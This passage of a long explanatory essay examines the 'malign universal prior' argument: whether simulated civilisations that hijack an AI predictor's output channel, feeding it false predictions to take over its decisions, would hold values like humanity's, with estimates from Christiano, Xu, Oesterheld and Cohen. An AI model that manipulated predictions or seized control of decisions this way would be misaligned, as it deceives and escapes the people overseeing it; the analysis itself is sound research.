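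Kin selection bears more directly on values. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is usually one half, so the gene tends to spread if the relative gains more than twice what the helper loses. Many birds, mammals, fish and insects look after their young. Nothing in Hamilton's reasoning is specific to Earth, so evolved beings elsewhere may well care about their relatives too.

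Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how selection could also favour help between unrelated animals that return favours. In a simple model, an animal does well to help partners who help it back if the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the partner gains. If the helper loses 1 unit and the partner gains 5, the chance must be greater than 20%. The animals must also be able to recognise one another, or live where they keep meeting the same partners.

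Taking over a distant output channel could also require enormous numbers of strangers to work together for a very long time, which would be difficult without rules about violence, property and promises. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 moral judgements of such behaviour in the records, 961 were favourable.

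The 60 societies are good evidence about humans but weaker evidence about civilisations in general, because they all belong to one species. The eye is a better example of convergence, since eye-like organs evolved independently at least 40 times. But even those lineages had a common ancestor, lived on one planet and used the same chemistry.

A civilisation could also have norms of cooperation without having the values we would want a powerful civilisation to have. These norms mainly protect members of a group, who can return favours and punish cheats. Humans have these norms, yet we slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. A civilisation in another world might likewise see us as outsiders whom its norms don't protect.

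The second gap is between behaviour and motive. Selection favours parents who feed their young, whether they do it out of love, out of duty or to stop the noise. These motives lead to the same behaviour until technology offers other ways to satisfy them, such as a device that stops the noise. Forethought makes a similar point about theories of wellbeing. People who value only pleasure and people who value getting what one wants both support better medicine today. With far more advanced technology, the first group might fill the universe with minds in permanent, undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless. Agreement about health, wealth and safety is largely agreement about means, so we can infer little from it about what a civilisation would do once it had all the means it wanted.

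### How a different history would change values

Darwin argued in 1871 that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (Street, 2006) makes a similar point about lions. A male lion often kills cubs fathered by another male, and the mother soon becomes willing to mate with the killer. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was called for, and women might not resent them for it.

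These examples are consistent with kin selection. Hamilton's rule is the same for bees, lions and humans, but these species differ in how closely the members of a group are related, how many young they have and how much care the young need. A species whose members are all clones could evolve complete self-sacrifice, while one that releases millions of eggs into the sea is unlikely to evolve concern for any of them. The universality of natural selection is therefore an argument for divergence in values as well as overlap, since the same rule gives different results in different circumstances.

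A civilisation's intelligence would not necessarily bring its values closer to ours. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant mind could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. If so, we cannot conclude that a civilisation is humane just because it is advanced. But the thesis does not imply that all goals are equally common, and evolution might produce few minds with a goal like counting sand.

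Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile because it resembles a mathematical product, in which losing one factor can remove almost all the value. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the desire for variety might find the single best experience and replay it for ever, and we would regard the result as almost worthless. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the goals that programmers might give a machine, which could omit a component entirely. An evolved species is less likely to lack a component that solves a common problem, as boredom does by stopping animals from wasting time on things they have already learned. Even so, the amount of variety that satisfied another species might seem unbearably monotonous to us.

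Values also change without any change in biology. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that the recent spread of liberal values may also be contingent, and that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China.

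A civilisation in a simulated world may have had billions of years for changes like this. If values drift in random steps, two groups that start with the same values will typically be about 14 steps apart after a hundred steps each, and about 1,400 apart after a million. Eventually the starting point hardly matters, and our distant descendants' values could be as different from ours as any alien's. In a debate about AI, one participant argued that anyone who worries about alien values for this reason should worry almost as much about future generations of humans.

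However, biology may limit how far values drift. The dinosaur *Maiasaura* apparently cared for its young about 76 million years ago, and many animals still do. Drives that natural selection maintains could last as long as the species, unless its members learn to redesign themselves.

### Artificial successors

A civilisation that lasts long enough might build machines that can do everything its members can, and the machines might then take control. The argument from natural selection applies to the species that built them but not directly to the machines, whose goals would depend on how they were made and how well their makers understood what they were making.

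Christiano doubts that we should automatically welcome such successors. He thinks comparing them to corporations is as realistic as the view people often hold, that they are like children who will spread through the universe and create their own strange art. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that fills the galaxies with whatever the pursuit of profit has become once no customers are left.

Others think the goals of such machines are unlikely to be random. A system trained on its makers' records and rewarded for serving them might acquire many of their values. In a simulated world, though, the makers would not be human. The machines' values could differ from ours because their makers' values did, and also because the makers failed to pass those values on accurately. The second difference could cancel the first, but there is no reason to expect it to.

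Competition could also reshape the machines' goals. If many kinds of machine compete and build further machines, those best at acquiring resources will multiply, whatever else they value. Successors in very different worlds could then have similar values, but not because those values were good. Christiano's argument requires a civilisation that spreads through much of its world, so this kind of selection may be common among the civilisations relevant to his argument.

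Some successors could create a future that is worse than nothing by human standards. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behaviour, and that an indifferent superintelligence might give its worker machines a capacity for pain for the same reason. The result could be suffering on an enormous scale. How likely this is depends on which kinds of machine can suffer, which nobody knows.

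### Whether reflection brings minds together

None of these differences would last if careful thought eventually led all civilisations to the same values. Mathematicians in the Game of Life would discover the same prime numbers as ours. Moral realists hold that there are also moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, philosophers in the Game of Life might discover that suffering is bad.

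Street's argument about evolution is an objection to this view. Evolution has shaped many of our evaluative attitudes, and a realist has to explain how it is related to independent moral truths. If there is no relation, our attitudes could be near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that people who valued their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not it was true that children matter.

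Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that it is less implausible than most people assume for moral attitudes to track moral facts, and that the three main objections to this idea fail. If Artiga is right and the same process operates in other worlds, evolution would push civilisations towards shared values before they began to philosophise. On Street's account, evolution would lead different civilisations to different values. Street concludes that evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, so reflection could make a civilisation's values more coherent without bringing them closer to ours.

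Forethought doubts that moral realism would be enough to make civilisations behave alike. A civilisation might learn the truth and feel no desire to act on it. If moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, people might avoid learning truths that would require great sacrifices. Forethought also expects that the correct moral view, if there is one, would seem strange, even alien, to most people today. Civilisations that found it and acted on it might then agree with one another but not with us. Present-day humans might be horrified by what they did, even though humans who had reflected for long enough would approve. The share of human value that these civilisations left us therefore depends on whether we measure it by the values humans have now or by those we would reach after such reflection.

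If moral realism is false, agreement has to come from similar starting points and similar ways of reflecting. Forethought gives the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians and so want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of the many possible experiences is best. Reflection alone does not settle these questions, and if human value is like a product of several factors multiplied together, one different answer could lose most of the value. Humans agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little, and further reflection could move their values much further apart.

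Partial agreement could still be worth a lot. Suppose a millionth of a civilisation's resources belonged to members who cared about what humans care about. If value by human standards increases in proportion to resources, this would preserve about a millionth of the value that all the resources could produce. But if one well-run galaxy is nearly as good for humans as a billion of them, a millionth of the resources could be enough to preserve most of that value. Forethought imagines a similar bargain between two groups of humans, in which those with ordinary values get the Milky Way, those who want as much total happiness as possible get all the other galaxies, and both could end up with nearly everything they want.

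### How much resemblance should matter

Christiano argued in 2018 that we might be glad to see some beings flourish even if nobody had designed them to want what we want. The argument was about AI systems, though much of it concerned alien civilisations. Christiano distinguished caring about a being's welfare from being happy to let it decide what happens to the universe, since a conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still make terrible decisions for everyone else.

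Christiano's main argument starts from the golden rule. Suppose every civilisation runs a 10% risk of extinction when it tries to build an AI that shares its values. A civilisation could avoid the risk by simulating the evolution of another species and handing its world over to that species. If all civilisations did this, each would give up its own world and receive one from another civilisation, and none would go extinct. Selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and accept others as well, so each civilisation would have to test the simulated species and hand over its world only to a species that would do the same.

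Exact resemblance matters little in this argument. Christiano saw no reason why the inhabitants' lives should be worth less if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones. The case is strongest if the other species comes from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we do, because we could then easily have been in its place. Christiano guessed that choosing good successors could recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building AI that did not share our values. He thought further reflection might change this to 0% or to more than 90%.

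Readers objected that a simulation uses less computing power than the world that runs it, so a chain of full simulations could hand control only to smaller and smaller civilisations. They also objected that predicting a species' choices without simulating it in full requires a theory of alien societies that we do not have. One reader argued that a successor worth having must share our values at some level, since we would be using our own values to judge it. In any case, Christiano preferred to build AI that shares human values, because this would leave humanity free to hand over control later. AI alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that humans should not destroy themselves in the hope that aliens will make good use of the universe.

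When applied to the universal prior, the golden rule argument is least reassuring about the most worrying civilisations. The rule applies most naturally to beings who would respect our choices if they could. A civilisation that feeds strangers false predictions to take over their decisions fails that test, unless it does so for their benefit.

### One species from an unusual world

Almost everything written about alien values draws on one case, humanity. If we chose a trait with no idea how common it was, then found it in one randomly selected civilisation, we could expect about two-thirds of civilisations to have it. There would still be a 5% chance that fewer than 22% did, so a single case is only weak evidence of how common a trait is.

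In practice, we notice that humans value friendship, humour and fairness, and only then ask how common these traits are. Any species that sampled only itself would find the traits it values, even if no other species had them. Critics compare this to a man who shoots at a barn and then draws a target around the bullet hole. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species that thinks about meeting more powerful beings would want to know whether those beings would be kind. This makes kindness a fairer choice than humour, but the sample is still a single species.

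The universal prior makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. A short program needs simple rules, but simple rules need not produce three dimensions, atoms, gravity or stars. If the laws of our world take thousands of bits to specify and some other laws that produce civilisations take a few hundred, worlds like ours contribute a negligible part of the total weight. Our only example of a civilisation would then come from an unrepresentative kind of world.

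The Game of Life shows how much the physics of a simulated world could differ from ours. Energy is not conserved there, and some patterns send out gliders forever without fuel. Creatures might never need food and might compete only for space. A creature that could copy its whole pattern, including its memories, would have offspring with no childhood, and might feel nothing like parental love. In the soups of random programs described earlier, replicators spread by overwriting their neighbours, so reproducing and killing are often the same act. Kin selection and reciprocity would still apply if such creatures had relatives and met the same partners repeatedly, but they might not have lasting bodies by which to recognise one another.

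Different physics could still produce similar minds. Beings made of cells on a grid would still have to predict their surroundings, make plans and deal with one another, and these tasks may influence their values more than their physical makeup does. Nobody has been able to test this, because existing simulated replicators have no minds. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* warns that speculation about the preferences of simulated civilisations is likely to go wrong. The adviser in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* judges human values to be unusual, but Matolcsi stipulates this for the story and says it could have been the other way round.

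### A range for the difference

There is fairly good evidence that selection favours care for relatives and cooperation between repeated partners, that human societies praise cooperation, and that values can change a great deal within a few generations. We can only theorise about how strongly these findings apply to other physical worlds. There is no direct evidence about how often artificial successors replace their makers, whether reflection makes the values of different species more similar, or whether the parts of human value combine more like a sum or a product. On those questions, people rely on intuition and on arguments that others reject.

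Two sets of assumptions give a sense of the range. An optimist might suppose that 80% of civilisations keep the values of an evolved species, that half of these have values that overlap with ours enough to preserve 80% of attainable human value, and that all other civilisations preserve 10%. Civilisations would then preserve 38% of attainable human value on average. A pessimist might suppose that only 10% keep the values of an evolved species, that one in ten of these overlaps with ours to the same extent, and that all others preserve nothing. The average would then be 0.8%.

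| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that would cost humans most of the attainable value | 60% | 99% |
| Average share of attainable human value left | 38% | 0.8% |

The outcome would be better than the optimistic column shows if values widely converged after reflection, and worse than the pessimistic column shows if suffering were widespread. The figures apply to civilisations in general, but those that try to influence predictions may be quite different.

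The prior's weight on these civilisations varies very little across this range. If 60% of civilisations have values that would deprive us of most of what we could attain, counting only those civilisations reduces the weight by 0.7 bits, and if 99% do, the reduction is about 0.01 bits. Even if only one in a thousand did, the reduction would be 10 bits, while estimates of the length of a world with a civilisation differ by hundreds or thousands of bits. A typical civilisation's values therefore matter mainly for how much we would lose if it influenced our decisions.

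## How the values of those that exert influence differ from the average

A civilisation that never influences a prediction can do a predictor no harm, whatever its values. The civilisations that do influence predictions have got past several obstacles, and some values make it much easier to get past them than others. What matters is therefore the distribution of values among influential civilisations:

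P(values | influence) ∝ P(values) × P(reach | values) × P(try | values, reach) × effort

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide each product by the total to get shares that add up to 100%. P(values) is the share of the prior's weight on civilisations that falls on those with the given values, and the prior gives simpler worlds more weight. The next two factors are the chance that a civilisation gains control of an output channel and the chance that it then tries to use the channel. Effort is the share of the available reading rules, by weight, that a civilisation writes for once it tries.

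An illustrative example has three kinds of civilisation. Homebodies care only about their own world. Altruists care about the welfare of all beings, wherever they live. Spreaders want every universe to contain as many copies as possible of one structure, such as a certain crystal or a certain kind of mind.

| | Homebodies | Altruists | Spreaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all civilisations | 80% | 15% | 5% |
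| Chance of reaching a channel | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of trying | 0.1% | 10% | 20% |
| Effort | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Product | 0.000016 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Share of influence | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

Homebodies start with 80% of the weight but end up with about 0.1% of the influence, mostly because they rarely try to exert any. If they differed from the others only in reach, they would have 62% of the influence.

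The average outcome for humans could stay the same even though the mix changes so much. Suppose homebodies in charge of our future would preserve 10% of attainable human value, altruists 60% and spreaders 1%. The average is then 17%, both over all civilisations and when weighted by influence. Weighting by influence replaces many poor outcomes with a mixture of fairly good and nearly worthless ones.

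That result depends heavily on how altruists behave. If they tried half the time and with full effort, they would have 79% of the influence, and the average would rise to 48%. If they disliked misleading strangers and tried only 1% of the time, they would have 4%, and the average would fall to 3%. The conclusion that homebodies nearly disappear is much safer than any ratio between altruists and spreaders.

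Homebodies might still use a channel to avoid being switched off, which Cohen expected to be the most common motive. Cohen put the further decision to mislead at 5 bits, which implies that one in 32 civilisations that write to a channel tries to mislead the predictor. The other 31 imitate the data and want nothing from the predictor, so the danger depends on the values of the civilisations that mislead.

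### Concern for other universes, patience and appetite

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) studies a closely related question, namely which civilisations could cooperate with others that they will never meet. According to Oesterheld, these civilisations must care about the state of the world and not only about their own actions or states of mind, and their concern must extend to distant places where other cooperators live. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who have art, science and advanced decision theory but care only about Namuhs, and not even about simulated ones. Their bodies could not exist under our physics. The Namuhs might understand the universal prior perfectly and have no reason to influence it, because a universe like ours could never contain anything they value.

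A civilisation can care about what happens in other universes without being kind. One that wanted unbelievers everywhere to suffer would meet this requirement as easily as one that wanted everyone to be happy.

Patience matters because a civilisation may have to study its physics and other worlds for a very long time before it can send anything useful. If it discounted future benefits by only a millionth per year, a benefit a billion years away would be worth about 10^(−434) times as much as the same benefit today. Its goals also have to last until the work is finished, which favours civilisations that can stop their values from drifting. This may be easier for machines that can copy their goals exactly than for a species that raises children.

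The third trait is an appetite for resources. Suppose a civilisation can spend 1% of its resources on a one-in-10,000 chance of multiplying everything it controls by a million. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, the expected gain is about a hundred times what it already has, so it accepts. If it values the logarithm of the quantity, the expected gain is about 0.0014 and the certain loss is about 0.01, so it declines. A civilisation content with a few galaxies would therefore ignore many opportunities that a spreader would take.

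*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also suggests that civilisations could use each universe they take over to exert further influence on the prior, and so take over more. Xu is unsure whether this matters much. Each additional universe may add little, because most of a civilisation's influence may already come from its simplest world.

Different traits could matter for trivial decisions, which offer no resources worth having. Xu thinks civilisations that simply want to make good predictions might do best there, since they would make an effort where others saw nothing to gain. They may be less harmless than they seem, because they could also want to make our universe easier to predict.

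### Closer to human values or further away

The best argument that selection favours more agreeable civilisations is that the reasoning that leads them to try to exert influence can also support cooperation. Those that try to influence a predictor that never runs their program probably treat their choices as evidence about, or as logically linked to, what happens elsewhere. Oesterheld illustrates how such reasoning can support cooperation with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In it, 20 people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate, which gives each of the other 19 players $2, or defect, which earns them $5. Each player gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates. If the others' choices are held fixed, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if a player's cooperating makes each of the others at least 14 percentage points more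 likely to cooperate, they should expect to gain by it.

Oesterheld applies Hofstadter's idea of superrationality to civilisations in separate universes, arguing that if we take distant civilisations' values into account, that is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere take ours into account. The civilisations we help need not be able to repay us directly, as long as they would help others in the same way. A civilisation that reasons like this and influences the prior might leave room for human values.

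In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) expects civilisations that reason about one another without any contact to form a kind of society rather than just a set of bargains. Each would have some say over what the whole society values or tolerates. Behaviour that is common among them would become an obvious standard to agree on, and a civilisation could oppose a practice by refusing certain trades. Critch thinks many ordinary human values are probably such norms. If so, influential civilisations may share more of our values than their different origins would suggest.

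Humans also seem to judge distant things by simpler standards than nearby ones. Oesterheld describes research by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 if, for example, marijuana were legal or climate change had been brought under control. The main predictor of support for a policy was whether people thought it would make future society more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less. If other species also care about distant places in this way, they might want things for our universe that we would want for theirs. But the studies did not ask about aliens, and people may disagree about what counts as moral.

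Other considerations suggest that the values of influential civilisations are less like ours. Most humans behave much more like homebodies than like altruists. Oesterheld notes that many people would save a child drowning in front of them but give little to help children far away, and people have even less contact with other universes. Selection for concern about other universes therefore selects against a typical human trait. Wyeth suspects that this concern rests on a philosophical mistake. If so, the influential civilisations would also be the ones that had made that mistake.

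The norms that Critch describes could also keep the best civilisations out of the influential group. A civilisation that respected strangers' right to run their own affairs would not distort their predictions, so it would have little or no part in that influence. One reader of *Acausal normalcy* supposes that anyone who tries to exploit such norms loses the benefits of cooperation. That loss may deter some exploiters, but not a spreader with nothing to gain from cooperation. Patience may also favour artificial successors, and Critch strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

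Oesterheld argues that a way of making decisions can in principle be combined with almost any values, so sophisticated reasoning is weak evidence of kindness. Civilisations that only imitate data may well resemble the average, or be more cautious. Those that mislead predictors are selected more directly for an appetite for influence and a lack of scruples than for benevolence, so their values are probably further from ours than the average civilisation's.

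### When rivals pull in opposite directions

Even civilisations with hostile values would do little damage if those with opposite aims cancelled each other out. Suppose a predictor has to estimate the chance that a policy will succeed. The ordinary explanation has 20% of the weight and gives a 50% chance. Civilisations that want the policy have 41% of the weight and predict certain success, while those that oppose it have 39% and predict certain failure. The forecast is 51%, close to the 50% it would be if none of them had interfered.

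The influences of different worlds do not cancel out if one simple world outweighs the rest, as Xu thinks it may. If four worlds take 100, 103, 105 and 110 bits to specify and are otherwise equal, the simplest has 86% of their combined weight. Even if the other three all pushed in the opposite direction, most of its influence would remain. But there are also more long programs than short ones. If there were one suitable world of 100 bits, two of 101, four of 102 and so on up to 109, each length would contribute equally, and the simplest world would have only a tenth of the total. Nobody knows how quickly the number of suitable worlds grows with length, so a single world could dominate, but this is far from certain.

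Xu's other objection, that different civilisations care about different decisions, is plausible for specialised interests. A civilisation that loves a certain kind of music might influence a decision about concert halls without competition. The objection is less plausible for the decisions with the highest stakes. Almost every civilisation with an interest in our universe would want to influence which AI system we build, since that could determine how all our resources are used.

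The argument for cancellation is also weaker because those decisions have more than two options. If a hundred equally influential civilisations each want us to run a different program, each program gets 1% of their combined weight, so their influence does not cancel out. A predictor that follows the most likely forecast might then choose any of the programs after a tiny change in the weights. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a related point by Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on decision theory. A predictor that expected many simulators to interfere would have a strong reason to estimate the distribution of their aims rather than assume that they cancelled out.

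Xu suggests that rivals could take turns by chance, but this works poorly if each randomises independently. If a hundred civilisations each act with a probability of 1%, the chance that exactly one acts on any given decision is 37%, the chance that none does is 37%, and the chance that several clash is 26%. If random events differ between copies of a civilisation, some copies of each of the hundred will act on every decision, so the civilisations will still clash, but with a hundredth of the weight. Oesterheld discusses a similar puzzle in which 20 people each win a billion dollars for sending a telegram, but only if exactly five of them send one. If they choose independently, their best strategy is for each to send one with probability one quarter, which succeeds only about 20% of the time.

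A shared lottery would work better. Every civilisation could apply the same arithmetical rule to a description of the decision, divide the result by a hundred and use the remainder to pick the winner. They would all get the same answer without communicating. But they would first have to choose the same rule and the same list of rivals, which could be hard if they cannot compute the prior and can only guess who else is in it.

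### Bargains weighted by influence

Rivals could also agree on a common goal. Xu mentions acausal trade, in which civilisations that cannot communicate predict one another's behaviour and act as if they had made a deal. Oesterheld argues that under the best such deal, every participant would maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. If each participant instead gave extra weight to its own values, they could all gain by trading further.

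Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld points out that if a millionaire and a beggar gave their preferences equal weight, the millionaire would spend half a fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Both will want a deal only if it leaves each of them better off, and gains should probably be proportional to the resources each contributes. For the universal prior, the relevant resource is influence over predictions. A civilisation whose world takes 20 more bits to specify than a rival's would therefore have about a millionth of the rival's bargaining weight, if they were otherwise equal.

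When resources are divided to maximise a weighted sum of two civilisations' values, the split depends on how each civilisation values resources. If both value resources linearly and want incompatible things, the sum is highest when everything goes to the one with the larger weight. If both value the logarithm of their resources, the sum is highest when each gets a share equal to its weight. With weights w and 1 − w and shares x and 1 − x, shifting resources between them stops helping when w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. Linear civilisations could get the same shares on average by holding a lottery with the weights as odds.

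Suppose a deal divides a hundred billion galaxies in proportion to influence. The table shows how much attainable human value would remain for different shares of influence held by civilisations with human-like values.

| Human-like share of influence | Value proportional to galaxies | Value proportional to square root | Value proportional to logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 91% |
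| 1% | 1% | 10% | 82% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 45% |

The last column uses the logarithm of one plus the number of galaxies. In a winner-take-all contest, a 1% chance of winning would be worth 1% on average in all three columns. An even split of influence among a hundred civilisations, however, could be a disaster by one standard and mostly acceptable by another. For human-like values, the advantage of a bargain over a contest thus depends on how quickly the value of each additional galaxy falls.

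Shared aims could improve these figures. For example, a hundred equally influential civilisations might each put half their weight on a common concern, such as preventing suffering, and half on a private one, such as their own religion. Resources spent on the common concern benefit all hundred civilisations instead of one, so if values simply add, the best bargain spends everything on it. A human-like civilisation with 1% of the influence would then get half of what it could have wanted. Oesterheld makes a similar argument for favouring widely shared values, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate should both give up some of their funding and donate it to a cause they agree on. Likewise, if opposed influences cancel out, the aims that both sides share could remain.

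Oesterheld also explains when this fails. Some civilisations might protect their private concerns from any compromise, and others might have only private concerns. In one example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have a hundred tons of steel in separate universes. Any steel that one uses for the other's goal is lost to their own, so they have nothing to trade. The spreaders in the earlier example are in the same position unless some of them can make another's favourite structure with fewer resources. They might still agree to stop wasting resources on competition, but they would have no reason to use any on human values. If spreaders have 73% of the influence, a bargain may do little more than divide territory among them.

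Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* describes a similar coalition, a set of powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. They might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom's description does not determine what such a coalition would want, and the theory of bargaining between universes is not developed enough to work it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists further papers from 2017 to 2025 on Oesterheld's idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The centre no longer treats it as a research priority.

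### Letting the prior supply a goal

Christiano suggested that a desperate humanity could use this influence for its own ends. In Xu's description of the proposal, people would use the universal prior to build a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome) and let that function control the entire future. Simulated civilisations would want to influence few decisions more than this one, so Xu expects the function to represent the values of some simulated world. If civilisations had already made bargains, the function might also include some fraction of human values.

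Christiano called this a "Hail Mary", after the long, hopeful pass that a losing team throws at the end of an American football game. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) also uses the term, for a way of giving a superintelligent AI beneficial values when better methods prove too difficult. One of those better methods is to have the AI work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

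A rough calculation shows how much value Christiano's version might preserve. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilisations control the result, that the result is worthless otherwise, and that human-like values have 1% of the civilisations' influence. Suppose also that the civilisations are equally likely to have struck a proportional bargain or to leave everything to a single winner. If human value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the expected value is 0.9% of the maximum, with or without a bargain. If it is proportional to the logarithm of that number, a bargain preserves 82% and a winner-takes-all contest preserves 1% on average, so the expected value is about 37% of the maximum.

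These figures could look good to people who otherwise expected extinction or an AI system with worthless goals, but they would look poor to anyone with even a modest chance of building AI that shares human values. They also leave out futures worse than extinction. If another 1% of the influence belonged to civilisations that would use their share to create things as bad as our best future is good, the expected gain in the proportional case would disappear.

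## Whether such civilisations outweigh the ordinary explanation of the data

A civilisation with values different from ours can do damage only if it still has significant weight after a predictor has seen the camera's data. Its world, its channel and its choice to use that channel all take bits to specify. Christiano argued that the civilisation more than recovers these bits through the anthropic update, by choosing carefully what to imitate.

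### How selective imitation saves bits

Suppose a prior gives equal weight to 1,024 data streams. Four of them feed important decisions, and the other 1,020 come from rocks, dust clouds and idle cameras. The ordinary explanation of any one stream takes 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. A civilisation that wants influence imitates one of the four at random, so specifying which one takes only 2 bits. This saves 8 bits, but the civilisation's world, channel and choices must also be specified. If those take 5 bits, the explanation involving the civilisation takes 7 in total and is eight times as probable as the ordinary one. If they take 12 bits, it takes 14 and is one-sixteenth as probable.

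More generally, let Z be the share of the prior's weight on streams worth imitating. A civilisation that imitates those streams in proportion to their weight saves log₂(1/Z) bits, and it outweighs the ordinary explanation if this saving is larger than the number of bits needed to specify its world, channel and choices. Such a civilisation will imitate our world less often if our laws are complicated, so complicated laws lengthen both explanations. This removes much of the advantage that a civilisation seems to get from living in a simpler world than ours.

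In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates two of the fractions that make up Z.

| What the civilisation imitates | Xu's fraction | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only universes whose version of the prior favours its own world | one in a million to one in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Only important decisions | one in a thousand | 10 |
| Both restrictions together | one in a billion to one in a trillion | 30 to 40 |

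Xu is unsure of the first fraction and calls the second conservative. In a 2018 discussion, Christiano supposed that only one string in a quadrillion might be worth influencing, which would save 50 bits instead of 10. The savings would still be less than Xu's central estimate of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for a world with a civilisation and a reading rule. On Xu's figures alone, the civilisation falls about 90 to 100 bits short.

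But Xu's fractions leave out the civilisations' largest advantage. Most programs that simulate a world don't read anybody's sensor, and many of those worlds contain no life. The ordinary explanation needs extra bits to specify a world with life and a rule that finds a device in it, whereas a civilisation that chooses to imitate only decision-makers has already met both restrictions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out, for example, that a civilisation interested only in decision-makers never considers uninhabited planets. If finding a sensor takes hundreds of bits, as in the comparison between a cell and a hard drive, the advantage could easily exceed 128 bits.

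X4vier's 2018 post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* objected, among other things, that a civilisation would have an awkward output channel. Christiano replied that the camera is awkward too. X4vier then pointed out that equal awkwardness is not enough for Christiano's argument. Nearly all of the ordinary explanation's length is used to specify how to read the camera, so the civilisation can outweigh that explanation only if its own channel is much shorter to specify. X4vier accepted Christiano's answer that the civilisation can look for the least awkward channel available, already knows a good deal about which version of the prior is in use, and can concentrate on important decisions without any program having to define importance.

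Another pseudonymous writer, interstice, examined the second of these advantages in the 2020 post *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior*. The writer accepted an "importance update", which restricts attention to important decisions, but doubted a "lexical update", which comes from knowing the reference machine. A civilisation whose world is simple on one machine might care mainly about other worlds that are simple on that machine. If our world is simple only on a different machine, the civilisation would be less motivated to influence us, which might cancel out what it gained by guessing our machine correctly.

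Christiano replied that the predictor's own version of the prior determines the complexity of our world under both explanations, so there is no separate, "true" measure of simplicity by which the civilisation does worse. The ordinary explanation then has to specify that someone in our world makes important predictions and that they use this particular machine, both of which the civilisation has already assumed. This persuaded interstice, who added a note at the top of the post saying that the lexical update was real after all. Even a short program that found important uses of any given prior would need a description of the machine as input, which the civilisation would not need.

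### The megabyte of data

Xu also supposes that an important decision has a megabyte of data behind it, and infers that a program that uses 10 to 1,000 bytes to produce a civilisation has nearly a million left. Those bytes could specify a world whose inhabitants care about that decision. But they help such civilisations outweigh the ordinary explanation only if that explanation also needs about a million bytes, and it probably needs far fewer.

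interstice guessed that the laws of physics take a few hundred bits, and that specifying our place in space and time, an input method and our branch of quantum history brings the total to more than 10,000. That is about 1,250 bytes, which is 800 times less than a megabyte and close to the top of Xu's range for a world with a civilisation. Some of the 10,000 bits also describe chance events, which a civilisation would have to guess as well.

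Xu's own fractions lead to the same conclusion. The importance of the decision and the choice of reference machine together account for only 30 to 40 bits. Everything the data reveal about the predictor would take eight million bits only if situations like ours were as rare as one in 2^8,000,000. The comparison between bytes and a megabyte therefore gives no reason to expect the civilisation to outweigh the ordinary explanation.

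### Cohen's estimates

In the 2021 exchange, Cohen gave the most detailed published estimate of how complex an explanation involving a simulated civilisation would be. Cohen later lowered the figure for the channel after Christiano suggested that a program could search for signals that a civilisation had deliberately made easy to notice.

| Step | First estimate (bits) | Range | Later estimate (bits) | Range |
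|---|---|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10 to 50 | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| It makes good guesses about the channel | 40 | 18 to 150 | 25 | 15 to 60 |
| It decides to imitate important data | 15 | 8 to 35 | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| It later decides to mislead | 5 | 1 to 12 | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **Total** | **96** | 47 to 277 | **81** | 44 to 187 |
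| **Rival: a program that makes the anthropic update directly** | **30** | 18 to 100 | **30** | 18 to 100 |

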